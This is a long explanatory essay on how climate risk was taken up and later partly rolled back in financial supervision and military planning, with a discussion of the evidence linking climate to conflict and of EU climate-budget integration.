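His remedies were modest. He wanted companies to publish better information about their emissions and plans, and suggested that regulators use stress tests to see how firms would fare under different climate policies. He rejected speeding up green investment by changing capital rules, which set how much shareholders' money a bank must have to absorb losses. He said climate policy was for governments. This restraint kept climate within a central bank's legal mandate, but limited what regulation could do for the climate. For example, a bank can cut its own risk by selling its coal loans to a private fund, but the mine goes on producing.

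### Disclosure, scenarios and supervisors' expectations

In 2015 companies could choose among nearly 400 climate disclosure schemes, which made their figures hard to compare. That December the Financial Stability Board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an industry-led group that Carney had proposed, with Michael Bloomberg as chairman. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies report on climate under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It also asked them to explain how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of two degrees or less.

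The recommendations were voluntary, but several governments, including Britain's, later made them compulsory for large companies. The Financial Stability Board disbanded the task force in October 2023. By then the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the foundation that sets the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States, had built the recommendations into a climate standard. That standard binds companies only where a government adopts it. It also covers only facts that matter to investors' returns, a test known as financial materiality. The European Union went further and required companies to report the harm they do to the climate even if it costs their investors nothing.

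Central banks needed a shared set of assumptions about the future, which companies' reports could not give them. Eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) in December 2017, and it had 143 members by January 2025. The network has no power over its members, and its 20-person secretariat sits at the French central bank. According to the Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, the network's scenarios give supervisors a common starting point for analysing climate risk. Each scenario combines a path for climate policy with the resulting temperatures, energy prices and economic growth.

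Supervisors also told firms directly what they expected. The Bank of England issued a supervisory statement in 2019 and sent a letter to chief executives in July 2020. Clyde & Co's *Banks and insurers have more work to do on climate* (2022) reports that the Bank told firms to make climate part of everyday risk management, find out how vulnerable their customers are, and get their boards to take a long-term view. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a similar guide in 2020. These expectations are less binding than law, but a supervisor can raise them at every annual review and order a bank to fix any problems it finds.

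American regulators were late to act on climate risk. The Federal Reserve joined the network three years after its founding, as its 96th member. It and two other regulators did not issue climate principles for large banks until October 2023. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024.

### How a climate stress test works

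An ordinary stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a deep recession. A climate stress test uses the same method but starts from a change in policy or weather. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) included a scenario in which the price of carbon emissions jumps between 2022 and 2024. Economists first estimated the effect on each industry. Over the three years, the European economy would still grow, by 7.4% instead of 10.5%, but mining and quarrying would be around 30% smaller than without the shock.

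Banks then had to estimate the loan losses that lower output would cause. A cement maker can pass only part of a higher carbon cost on to its customers, so its profits shrink and it becomes more likely to miss its loan payments. The bank's expected loss is the amount lent, times the share of borrowers who default, times the share of each defaulted loan that the bank never recovers (the loss given default).

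Suppose a bank has lent 100 million to heavy industry, expects 2% of the loans to default and recovers 60% of each defaulted loan. Its loss given default is 40%, and its expected loss is 100 million × 2% × 40%, or 0.8 million. If the carbon price raises the default rate to 5%, the expected loss rises to 2.0 million.

Floods increase banks' credit losses mainly by raising the loss given default. If a borrower owes 160,000 on a house worth 200,000, the bank has a margin of 40,000. If a flood cuts the house's value to 140,000 and the bank has to sell it, the bank loses at least 20,000. Floods can therefore increase losses even if they make no one more likely to default. Insurance may cover the damage, but fewer than a quarter of the banks in the ECB's exercise included private insurance in their flood projections.

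The timing of a loss matters as much as its size. If the extra 1.2 million in the industrial example falls in a single year, it could wipe out that year's profit on the loans. Spread over 30 years, it comes to 40,000 a year, which the bank could cover by charging slightly more interest.

### What the 2022 tests found

The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) covers the country's largest insurers and seven lenders that provide about 70% of bank lending to British households and businesses. The Bank tested these firms against three 30-year scenarios. Under early action, governments tighten climate policy steadily from 2021. Under late action, they wait a decade and then act abruptly, which pushes the carbon price from $30 a tonne in 2030 to more than $1,000 in 2050, causes a short recession and raises unemployment to 8.5%. Under no additional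 action, warming reaches 3.3 degrees by 2050. The Bank reached that figure by bringing forward damage that scientists would expect between 2050 and 2080, because most of it would otherwise have fallen outside the test.

Banks lost most under late action, where losses were 30% higher than under early action. Their loan losses more than doubled, adding about £110 billion over the period. Around 40% of that came in the first five years of the transition, or roughly £9 billion a year. With no additional action, loan losses were only about 50% above normal, though Bank of England staff thought the lenders had overlooked some physical damage and that correcting for it would raise the total to about the late-action level. Even with the damage brought forward, unchecked warming cost banks no more by 2050 than a sudden climate policy, because the worst of it would still come later. The test therefore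 still had the mismatch in time that Carney had described, which it was meant to address.

The projected losses would reduce the annual profits of banks and insurers by an average of 10–15%. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the cost of moving to net zero emissions without a substantial effect on their capital, and it did not use the results to set capital requirements. The projections could be too high because the test assumed that firms would keep the same loans and investments for 30 years, or too low because it left out trading losses. Banks that had lent to the same company also estimated very different losses, with the highest estimates on average ten times the lowest.

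Customers would bear a large part of the cost. With no additional action, about 7% of the British households that the insurers cover could lose their insurance, because no one would insure their homes or they could not afford the premium. 10% of the postcode areas accounted for 45% of the mortgage losses. Insurers mostly write one-year contracts, so they can raise prices or leave an area as the risk grows. This protects the insurers, which is their supervisor's job, but may leave households unable to mortgage their homes.

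The ECB published its results two months later. Forty-one banks estimated combined losses of around €70 billion from the three-year carbon price shock, a severe drought and heatwave, and widespread floods. In the ECB's ordinary stress test the year before, 50 banks had projected losses of almost €400 billion, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. The two figures are not comparable because the climate scenarios included no recession and covered only about a third of the banks' lending and investments. The ECB said that €70 billion significantly understated the risk. Tripling it to allow for the excluded lending and investments would give about €210 billion, just over half the ordinary figure, though a recession could add a great deal.

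The ECB's more reliable finding was that banks gave climate little weight in their own calculations. Around 60% had no well-integrated framework for testing climate risk. Only 20% considered climate when granting loans, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test* (2022). Except in mining, the banks' estimated default rates hardly changed between scenarios in which industries fared very differently. Most banks also planned the same strategy for a given industry in every scenario. British banks had organised well for climate risk, with committees and named senior managers responsible for it, but few had set numerical limits on the risk they would take. In Persson's terms, they had integrated climate into their procedures more than into their decisions.

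### How large is the risk?

Sceptics dispute that climate change threatens the financial system. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued to a US Senate committee in 2021 that a financial crisis requires a sudden shock to heavily indebted banks, while climate change and climate policy develop slowly enough for lenders to adjust. Businesses fail all the time as technology changes, he argued, and their shareholders lose money without bringing down the banks. He suspected that regulators were using financial stability to justify steering credit away from fossil fuels, which voters had not authorised. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in May 2023 that climate change is real but does not pose a serious risk to large American banks or the country's financial stability.

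Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a transition could happen. Carney also thought that an early and predictable transition would pose little danger. He worried that governments would delay and then act abruptly, or that investors would suddenly expect them to. Cochrane and Waller doubt that this could happen fast enough to catch banks unprepared, since most company loans last only a few years and a bank can decline to renew them.

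The 2022 results support the sceptics' view that banks would survive. In the late-action scenario, British banks faced a recession and a carbon price many times higher than any government had planned, and they came through without serious damage to their capital. Carney had mentioned lawsuits involving two American coal companies, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy. Both filed for bankruptcy the following year, largely because of debt and cheap gas, and no banking crisis followed. Neither test modelled a sudden panic across many markets, which Carney feared most, so this evidence does not rule one out. The ECB found that energy prices rose by broadly similar amounts in its carbon price shock and its analysis of the war in Ukraine. The war scenarios were worse for the economy because they added uncertainty and a long downturn, which a climate shock might or might not bring.

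The NGFS's figures for physical damage lost credibility after a study behind them proved to be flawed. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would leave world income about 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been. The NGFS used their damage estimates in the long-term scenarios it released that November. Other researchers then showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results, and the journal retracted the paper in December 2025. The retraction weakens the network's recent warnings about the cost of inaction. It does not affect the 2022 stress tests, which used scenarios from 2021 and in which British banks' losses were largest under a sudden change in policy.

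### How regulators reversed course

The Federal Reserve left the NGFS on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, saying that the network's work had spread to issues outside the Fed's legal mandate (Federal Reserve, 2025). *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that Republicans in Congress had criticised its membership. The governors voted 5–0 with two abstentions, according to Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, followed on 21 January. The NGFS (2025) replied that it "regrets but respects" the Fed's decision and pointed out that the Fed had never led any of its working groups. The network lost prestige and the central bank of a large economy, but kept its scenarios and staff.

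The bank principles lasted two years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, withdrew from them in March 2025, calling them "overly burdensome and duplicative". On 16 October all three regulators rescinded them with immediate effect. They said in *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (Federal Reserve, 2025) that existing standards already require banks to manage every material risk. *Prudential regulators rescind interagency climate risk management principles for large banks* (Orrick, 2025) reports that they also worried the principles could distract banks from other risks. Critics called the decision politically motivated.

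The regulators' reasoning is hard to fault legally, since a bank that ignored a serious flood risk in its mortgages would breach the general standards with or without climate principles. But the principles were meant to make sure someone asked about such risks. No statute required the principles, so the regulators could drop them in a day.

The SEC's rule took much longer to undo, although it had never taken effect. It would have required listed companies to report how they manage climate risks and what severe weather costs them, and many to report their greenhouse gas emissions too. Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024, a month after adopting it. Under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court on 27 March 2025 but did not repeal it. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the SEC took the unusual step that July of asking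 the court to decide the case anyway. The court refused in September and put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it.

The SEC proposed to rescind the rule on 29 May 2026, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule* (2026). The public had until 3 August to comment. Earlier in May, a coalition of state attorneys general and businesses had asked the court to strike the rule down without waiting. According to DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026), the court could dismiss the case as moot if the SEC rescinds the rule first. No judge would then have ruled on whether the SEC may require such disclosure, and a later commission could try again. The formal procedure for changing rules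 slows repeal as well as adoption, so the rule had stayed on the books for more than two years, though no company had to follow it during that time.

Other regulators retreated less. The Basel Committee, which writes global standards for bank regulation, had considered making climate disclosure compulsory for banks, but in June 2025 it published a framework that each country may adopt or ignore. In December 2025 the European Union's governments and parliament agreed on cuts, known as the omnibus, that limit compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. Most companies covered by the original law no longer have to report. The EU presented the cuts as a way to reduce paperwork and help its companies compete, whereas the American agencies mainly argued that climate rules were unnecessary or beyond their powers.

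### What still binds in late 2026

Supervisors in Europe can still penalize a bank for neglecting climate risk. In November 2025 the ECB announced penalties of €187,650 against ABANCA, a Spanish bank that had missed a deadline to assess which climate and environmental risks were material to it. The sum was very small for a bank of that size, but the deadline was set in a binding order, and the penalty grew with each day of delay. The ECB used its general power to enforce sound risk management and did not need a climate law. American regulators said the same kind of power made their own climate principles unnecessary.

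In December 2025 the Bank of England replaced its 2019 expectations on climate risk with more detailed ones, and British banks and insurers must still show supervisors how they manage that risk. Neither the Bank nor the European Central Bank has turned the results of its 2022 climate stress test into a general capital charge for climate. Large companies in the EU must still report under the narrowed sustainability reporting law, and some other countries, including Australia, now require climate reporting based on the ISSB's standard.

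American companies must still disclose climate risks that are material to their investors, under rules much older than the SEC's 2024 attempt. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) advises that these risks may belong in a company's account of its risk factors, business or legal proceedings. Each company decides for itself what is material, and risks a fraud claim if it misleads investors. Two firms with similar factories on the same flood plain can therefore report quite different things, which was the problem Carney's task force set out to solve.

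## What changed when militaries began planning for climate?

Armed forces plan decades ahead because a warship can take more than 10 years to develop and then serve for 30 or 40, so climate change fell within the period they already planned for. In September 2006, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the CNA Corporation convened 11 retired American generals and admirals to study what warming could mean for national security. CNA, which does much of its research for the US Navy, asked them to look 30 to 40 years ahead, the time it takes to develop new military capabilities.

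### The threat multiplier

The officers' report, published in April 2007, called climate change a "threat multiplier" for instability in the world's most volatile regions. They expected drought, floods and disease to make food and water scarcer in countries with already weak governments. People would then move or fight, extremists would gain recruits, and the United States might have to send troops.

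If climate change multiplies existing threats, it adds much danger only where there is danger already. Suppose a fragile country has a 10% chance of civil war in a given year and a stable one has a 0.1% chance. If failed harvests raise both risks by a fifth, the fragile country's risk rises by two percentage points and the stable country's by only 0.02. But the officers also predicted "widespread political instability and the likelihood of failed states", which would require a large multiplier. In 2014 the CNA board went further and called climate change a "catalyst for conflict" (Mogelgaard 2014, *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources as Key Factors*).

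The idea soon became law. In 2007 Senators John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, added a clause to the defence act for the following year. It required the Pentagon to consider the effects of climate change on its facilities, capabilities and missions in the Quadrennial Defense Review, the main planning document it then wrote every four years.

### How climate entered military planning

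The 2010 review was the first to treat climate change as a threat to national security, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010). Officials wrote that climate change does not cause conflict alone but "may act as an accelerant of instability or conflict". The subject took up three of the review's 105 pages, according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *National Security Goes Green* (2010).

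After that, climate entered the department's work mostly as added duties. President Obama ordered every federal agency to plan for climate change, and the Pentagon produced adaptation roadmaps in response. One Pentagon instruction, quoted in a bibliography kept by the water researcher Peter Gleick, required every part of the department to assess, "to the extent practicable", the effects of climate on natural resources at its bases. They had to adapt only where doing so did not conflict with the mission. In Persson's terms, the department had to consider climate but did not have to give it priority.

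The most useful exercise was the survey of bases. In October 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that the department had almost finished assessing more than 7,000 sites. The foreword to that year's roadmap by the Department of Defense (2014) mentions recurrent flooding around Hampton Roads in Virginia, the largest concentration of American military sites in the world. The Pentagon published results for about 3,500 sites in 2018, and roughly half reported some damage from drought, wind, flooding or other weather. A 2019 report to Congress found that 53 of 79 important bases already had recurrent flooding.

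Hurricane Michael did more to change military decisions than a survey did. The storm wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in October 2018, and the Air Force decided to rebuild it, at a cost of roughly $5 billion, with buildings designed for stronger winds and higher water. The clearest effect of climate on what the American military did was in construction. It is much harder to find a weapon or a deployment that planners chose differently because of a climate assessment.

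Planners also cut fuel use, often for reasons that had little to do with emissions. The Army estimated that in Afghanistan in 2007 it suffered one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys, so engines that burned less diesel saved lives. Free Government Information's *Quadrenial Defense Review (QDR) 2010 released* (2010) reported that the Navy planned to deploy a carrier strike group on biofuels and nuclear power by 2016. The group sailed that year, but its escort ships burned a blend that was only about a tenth biofuel. The Navy had paid around $26 a gallon for a test batch in 2012, and Congress then barred bulk purchases of such fuels unless they could compete with ordinary fuel on price.

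Climate war games also began early, but outside the armed forces. In 2008 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had teams play the United States, China, India and the European Union in climate negotiations set in 2015. In October 2021, after President Biden had made climate central to foreign and defence policy, the Pentagon's Climate Risk Analysis called for including climate in the department's own war games, strategies and budgets.

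For fiscal 2024, the Pentagon asked Congress for $5.1 billion that it labeled as climate spending, about 0.6% of its $842 billion request. This included money for stronger bases and more efficient engines, some of which the department would have wanted anyway, as with the World Bank's co-benefits.

NATO adopted a Climate Change and Security Action Plan in June 2021. The plan commits the alliance to assess each year how climate change affects its missions and installations, adapt its forces, develop a way to measure military emissions, and exchange information with partners. In 2022 NATO promised to cut the emissions of its own headquarters and commands by 45% by 2030. The target excludes members' tanks, ships and aircraft, which burn nearly all of the fuel.

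### Does a hotter climate cause conflict?

Whether soldiers need to care about climate beyond their own bases depends on whether it makes wars more likely. The strongest statistical case that it does came from Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, who pooled 60 studies. They used only studies that compared a place with itself over time, in the form

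conflict(i,t) = β × climate(i,t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

where i is a place and t a period. The term μ absorbs whatever is constant about a place, such as its terrain or colonial borders, and θ absorbs whatever affects every place at once, such as a jump in world food prices. The error term ε holds the remaining variation, and β measures how much conflict changes when a place is hotter or wetter than usual. This avoids a simple mistake, which would be to compare Norway with Somalia and attribute the difference to heat.

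For each standard deviation of warming or more extreme rainfall, violence between groups rose by 14% and violence between individuals by 4%, according to the median estimates. A year one standard deviation warmer than average is hotter than about five years in six. In such a year, a country with a 5% annual risk of civil conflict would face a risk of 5.7%. The three economists added that inhabited places would warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. If the effect scaled up in proportion, conflict between groups would rise by 28–56%.

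In *One effect to rule them all*, 26 researchers (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014) criticised a companion review of the same literature. They pointed out that 19 of its 22 studies of modern group conflict included African countries. Many of the studies counted the same wars, so the average looked more precise than it was. The studies covered conflicts from land occupations and riots to civil wars, and climate conditions from heatwaves to shifts in the Pacific Ocean. The critics compared pooling them to averaging the prices of apples and oranges. They also thought the sample favoured strong results, because it used one climate measure from each study, often the one with the largest effect, and left out later studies that re-examined old findings.

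They then reran the analysis on civil conflict alone, with all the main climate measures and the previous period's weather. The median effect fell to 3.5%, and the data could not exclude a large effect in either direction. Using earlier weather could miss violence that follows heat immediately, but with weather from the same period the estimate rose only somewhat and was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that research had failed to agree on an influence of climate, not that there was none.

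The original team's estimates have since fallen. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's 2015 update put the effect of temperature on group conflict at 11.3% per standard deviation. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024) more than doubled the team's sample, and slides on that work for the World Bank by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) gave a median of about 5%. IGC, a British-based research centre on growth in poor countries, cites about 2.5% for the same work in *Does climate change cause conflict*. That figure fits the projection of 4.9–9.8% more group conflict by 2050 in Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's column *Climate change and conflict*. The team still finds the effect statistically significant, but its size is now close to the critics' central figure. The two groups did not, however, count the same kinds of violence.

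Some of the opponents had already taken part in a joint exercise. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, interviewed 11 experts, including Burke and Buhaug, for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13% with two degrees of warming and 26% with four. All 11 judged other causes much more influential, above all poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent war.

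These figures are judgements, and the individual estimates for four degrees ranged from 10% to 50%. The geographer Mike Hulme complained in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study blurs climate with climate change. A drought in the 1920s counts as climate even if greenhouse gases did not contribute to it, so the 5% is not an estimate of the damage done by warming.

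The evidence supports the retired officers' metaphor better than their forecast, since climate does seem to multiply existing dangers, but so far by a small amount. In Indonesia, poor rains led to violence except where irrigation was good, and in India a guarantee of rural jobs weakened the link between failed monsoons and an insurgency. A cash grant in Mexico reduced the effect of heat on murders, though that effect returned within five years. If climate leads to violence largely through lost income, ministries of agriculture and welfare have the most useful remedies.

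### Should climate be a security matter?

Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting a problem as a threat to survival, which can justify urgency, secrecy and military spending that ordinary politics would not allow. Governments argued openly about securitising climate change in April 2007, when Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on the subject. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007) reports that more than 50 delegations spoke. Britain did not expect a decision. It wanted other members to recognise that climate change could threaten international peace, according to Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* (2007).

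Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, argued that an unstable climate would worsen competition for food, water and energy, and that preventing conflict was the UN Security Council's job. Papua New Guinea's representative, speaking for the Pacific islands, went further and said that rising seas threatened small islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations. He wanted the Council to keep the subject under review and consider what happens to a state's sovereignty when its land disappears, but not to negotiate emissions cuts.

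China replied that the Council had neither the "professional competence" nor the broad membership to handle climate change, which it considered essentially a question of development. Pakistan made a similar objection for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and complained of the Council's "ever-increasing encroachment" on other UN bodies. Their concern was partly about power, since every country has a vote in the General Assembly, while five permanent members, several of them very large emitters, can veto Council decisions. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict, but Russia vetoed it.

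The strongest argument for framing climate as a security issue is that it drew attention to the subject. In the year the CNA report appeared, two senators from opposing parties wrote climate into defence law, when Congress could not agree on emissions. Events have given less support to the worry that soldiers would take over the subject, at least in the United States, where the military spent its climate money mainly on its own buildings, fuel and research.

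A subtler problem is that security language encourages people to see migrants as a threat, and this alarm can win votes for border fences as easily as for irrigation. The CNA officers listed pressure on America and Europe to accept refugees among the threats. In the Council, an Italian minister cited an estimate that climate-related "population shifts" might involve 50 million people by 2010. Floods displace millions every year, mostly for a short time and within their own countries, but no permanent exodus on that scale had happened by 2010.

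### The American reversal and Europe's rearmament

Climate planning became a partisan issue even though retired generals had made the case for it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order on climate and national security. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". The Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies that month, including work on climate and migration. Its Minerva Initiative, which funded such research, had helped pay for Buhaug and colleagues' critique, so the department was also giving up a source of research that questioned the link between climate and war.

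Hegseth's staff still allowed commanders to assess the risks that weather poses to operations and to make bases more resilient. Congress had protected that work during Trump's first term by requiring the master plans of major bases to cover extreme weather and changing environmental conditions. The Pentagon can therefore still raise a substation above flood level, as long as it describes the work as resilience. Studies of how warming might destabilize other countries were easier to cancel than work that served the military's immediate needs.

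NATO's members also turned to other priorities after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their main strategy in 2022 called climate change "a defining challenge of our time", but their 2025 summit declaration in The Hague did not mention it. At that summit they agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go to infrastructure, civil preparedness and related purposes, so a government could probably count flood protection for a military port. The rest will buy more tanks, ships and aircraft, which will burn more fuel unless armies find ways to use less. Britain, France and the European Union had all adopted climate plans for defence by 2022, and Canada hosts a NATO-accredited centre on climate and security in Montreal. But NATO's 2021 climate plan sets no emissions target for national forces, so members can neglect it without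 breaking a commitment.

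## Does spreading a cause across all policy weaken it?

The Pentagon told its bases to adapt to climate change only where this did not conflict with the mission. Scholars of policy integration disagree about whether such an instruction counts as integration, because it lets an institution put its mission ahead of the new concern whenever the two conflict.

### Must the new concern come first?

Lafferty and Hovden, writing in *Environmental Politics* in 2003, took the strict position, arguing that integration should give environmental goals "principled priority" over the host ministry's own. Lafferty thought certain environmental goals deserved something close to a veto because some damage is irreversible. A government can repair a neglected road network but may never restore a collapsed fishery. But he accepted that a democracy has to settle such priorities by its normal procedures, even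 if it then puts the road first. In the review chapter *Policy Integration*, Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues report that Lafferty later gave a milder explanation of priority, that officials should make every effort to assess a policy's effects and to minimise unacceptable risks.

American law contains both the weak and the strong version. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency may then go ahead whatever the study finds, and the Supreme Court said in 1989 that the act forbids uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids agencies to do anything that would jeopardise the survival of a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied it to halt the almost complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee and protect a small fish called the snail darter. A committee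 of senior officials, which Congress had set up to grant exemptions, refused to exempt the dam. The veto held until 1979, when Congress exempted the dam itself, using the power that Lafferty thought elected politicians must keep.

Strict priority also cannot extend to every cause. Cairney's *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)* describes an ideal in which a problem gets high and consistent attention and solving it is the government's highest strategic priority. A ministry that puts climate first cannot also put gender equality first, so most causes that ask for a place in every field will have to be weighed against others.

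Andrew Jordan and Andrea Lenschow reviewed the research in 2010 and treated integration as a process anchored in a country's politics. They noted that many environmentalists would reply that "process is only process" and that only the state of the environment matters. They also noted that few researchers had traced the practical effects of integrated policies.

### Scoring the EU's climate budget

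Candel and Biesbroek (2016), in *Toward a processual understanding of policy integration*, assess how far a government has integrated a concern separately on four dimensions, each with four levels. The frame is whether leaders see the problem as one ministry's business or every ministry's. Involvement covers how many policy fields work on the problem and how often they deal with one another. Goals are how far each field's aims include the concern, and instruments are the laws, money and procedures that pursue those aims. The dimensions can move at different speeds, so leaders may describe a problem as every ministry's business while their government spends little on it.

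The European Union's 2014–2020 budget is a good test case because auditors have examined it. In 2013 European leaders agreed to devote at least 20% of EU spending to climate objectives. The European Commission reported in 2021 that it had met the target by spending €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that this figure was at least €72 billion too high and that about 13% of the budget went to climate action.

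The Commission had adapted the Rio markers and counted 100%, 40% or none of a programme's money, depending on how much it expected the programme to help the climate. Farm funding accounted for over 80% of the overstatement. The EU pays farmers income support, part of which depends on green practices. The Commission counted 20% of the rest as climate-relevant, as a stand-in for the penalty on farmers who break environmental and other rules, and then applied the 40% coefficient. Each €10,000 of these payments therefore added €800 to climate spending (10,000 × 20% × 40%), and together they added €17.5 billion. The auditors would have counted none of this money, saying that actual penalties were well below 20%, that small farmers faced none and that many others only got a warning.

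The Commission also counted €16.1 billion for farms in areas with natural handicaps, although these payments do not directly address climate change and encourage farmers to keep producing. It counted another €11.6 billion for village services and local development. The auditors sampled 17 projects from one of the two schemes in that category. Ten were for local roads, and two had a link to climate.

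The rules also varied between funds. Rail projects counted in full under one fund and at 40% under another. When the Commission recalculated one infrastructure fund's climate contribution using the coefficients it had designed for the following budget, the total rose from €11 billion to €21 billion.

The auditors called their figures indicative and did not estimate what the EU would have spent on climate without a target. Even 13% of the budget was roughly €144 billion. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 09/2022* (2022), ministers broadly agreed with the Commission that its method was an approximation. They considered the rules for 2021–2027 an improvement, but asked for a method that measures effects. The auditors had expected most of the problems to remain under those rules, which came with a higher target of 30%.

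The audit supports roughly the following scores on Candel and Biesbroek's scale, where 1 is the least integrated, though another reader might put any of them one level higher or lower.

| Dimension | Evidence from the EU's 2014–2020 budget | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Leaders agreed that spending across all fields should serve climate goals | 3 |
| Involvement | Farm, transport, regional, research and aid programmes took part, and the budget and climate departments jointly led the yearly reporting | 3 |
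| Goals | Research and regional funds had climate targets, the main infrastructure fund had none, and farm payments still rewarded production | 2 |
| Instruments | Departments shared a tracking method that ignored harmful spending, and the green conditions on farm payments mostly matched what farmers already did | 2 |

The programmes' goals and spending lagged behind leaders' understanding of the problem and the number of departments taking part. Candel and Biesbroek found a similar pattern in EU food security policy, where draft laws were more integrated than the final ones. Their scale does not measure results, but the auditors noted that emissions from EU farming, which accounted for half the reported climate spending, had not fallen since 2010.

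### How dilution happens

Sometimes officials ask the required question but do nothing with the answer. Runhaar and colleagues cite a study of regional development funding in which companies ticked a box on the application form to say that their project benefited environmental sustainability. Nobody had defined what counted as such a project, so the companies decided for themselves. American civilian agencies had complied in a similarly superficial way between 1965 and 1971, when they had to copy a budgeting reform that RAND analysts had brought to the Pentagon.

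Relabelling does more harm than an empty form because it changes the totals that politicians use to judge progress. EU farm payments are one example, and the World Bank's small climate co-benefits may be another. A spending target makes relabelling more tempting, since officials can reclassify a programme much faster than they can redesign it. France partly addresses the problem by also scoring spending that harms the environment. In 2020 it classed 6.6% of its national budget as favourable, 1.7% as unfavourable and 90.8% as having no effect. The EU's method had no negative score, so a village road that raised emissions could still count as climate spending.

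Spreading a cause across many bodies can also make it unclear who is responsible. At the end of the 1990s Sweden adopted 15 national environmental objectives and made agencies in fields such as energy and transport responsible for helping to meet them. Persson reports that a 2004 evaluation found limited progress, partly because the agencies thought their mandate was unclear. The government had not ranked the environmental objectives against its other goals, so individual civil servants sometimes had to settle conflicts between them. Persson also cites the political scientist B. Guy Peters, who warned that when many bodies share a task in a complicated way, it becomes harder to hold anyone accountable if it fails.

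Host bodies may also redefine a cause until it fits the work they already do. Financial supervisors took up climate change as a risk to banks, and banks can reduce that risk without cutting any emissions. The Pentagon's most durable climate work deals with flooded bases and storm damage, and has little to do with its aircraft emissions. It is hard to say when this becomes dilution, because a host seldom acts on a concern unrelated to its own aims. Runhaar and colleagues found that framing the environmental problem to fit the host's objectives helped in ten of the 21 cases where integration led to action on the ground. Redefinition weakens the cause when the host leaves out the part that matters most, such as cutting emissions.

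### What comparisons across many cases show

The broadest evidence comes from Runhaar and colleagues, who coded 97 cases of environmental integration from 70 peer-reviewed papers, most of them about Europe. They separated outputs, such as an environmental aim in a transport plan, from outcomes, meaning measures that were carried out, or their effects. Integration produced an output in 97% of cases and an outcome in 21 cases. The papers behind 31 of the other cases apparently never looked at outcomes. Where researchers did look, about a third of the cases had one.

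The outputs were often weak too. In 40% of the cases with outputs, the new policy lacked even basic coordination, because it neither avoided contradicting environmental goals nor compensated for the damage. Another 36% achieved basic coordination, and 12% gave environmental goals equal weight with those of the host policy area. Environmental goals took priority in only one case, so by Lafferty and Hovden's standard almost none of these policies integrated the environment.

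Of 13 strategies that covered several departments at once, eight achieved at least basic coordination, but only one led to action. Governments did better when they combined such strategies with cooperation between national, regional and local government, or brought in companies and other outside groups. That approach led to action in 13 of 41 cases.

The table shows how often each kind of tool coincided with action. Each percentage is the number of cases with outcomes divided by the number with outputs.

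| Tool | Cases with outputs | Cases with outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures such as monitoring, reporting and impact assessment | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| Voluntary initiatives | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| Organisational structures and resources | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Economic incentives | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| Information and guidance | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Constitutional or legal provisions | 46 | 8 | 17% |
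| Top-down regulation | 64 | 10 | 16% |

Procedures rank surprisingly high, given that critics associate them with box-ticking. They may work because they reach the routines of ordinary staff, which the reviewers found to be the most common barrier in cases without outcomes. But most governments used several tools at once, the numbers are small, and the reviewers warn that the figures are only indicative. Action may also lead to procedures, if governments add monitoring once they have something to monitor.

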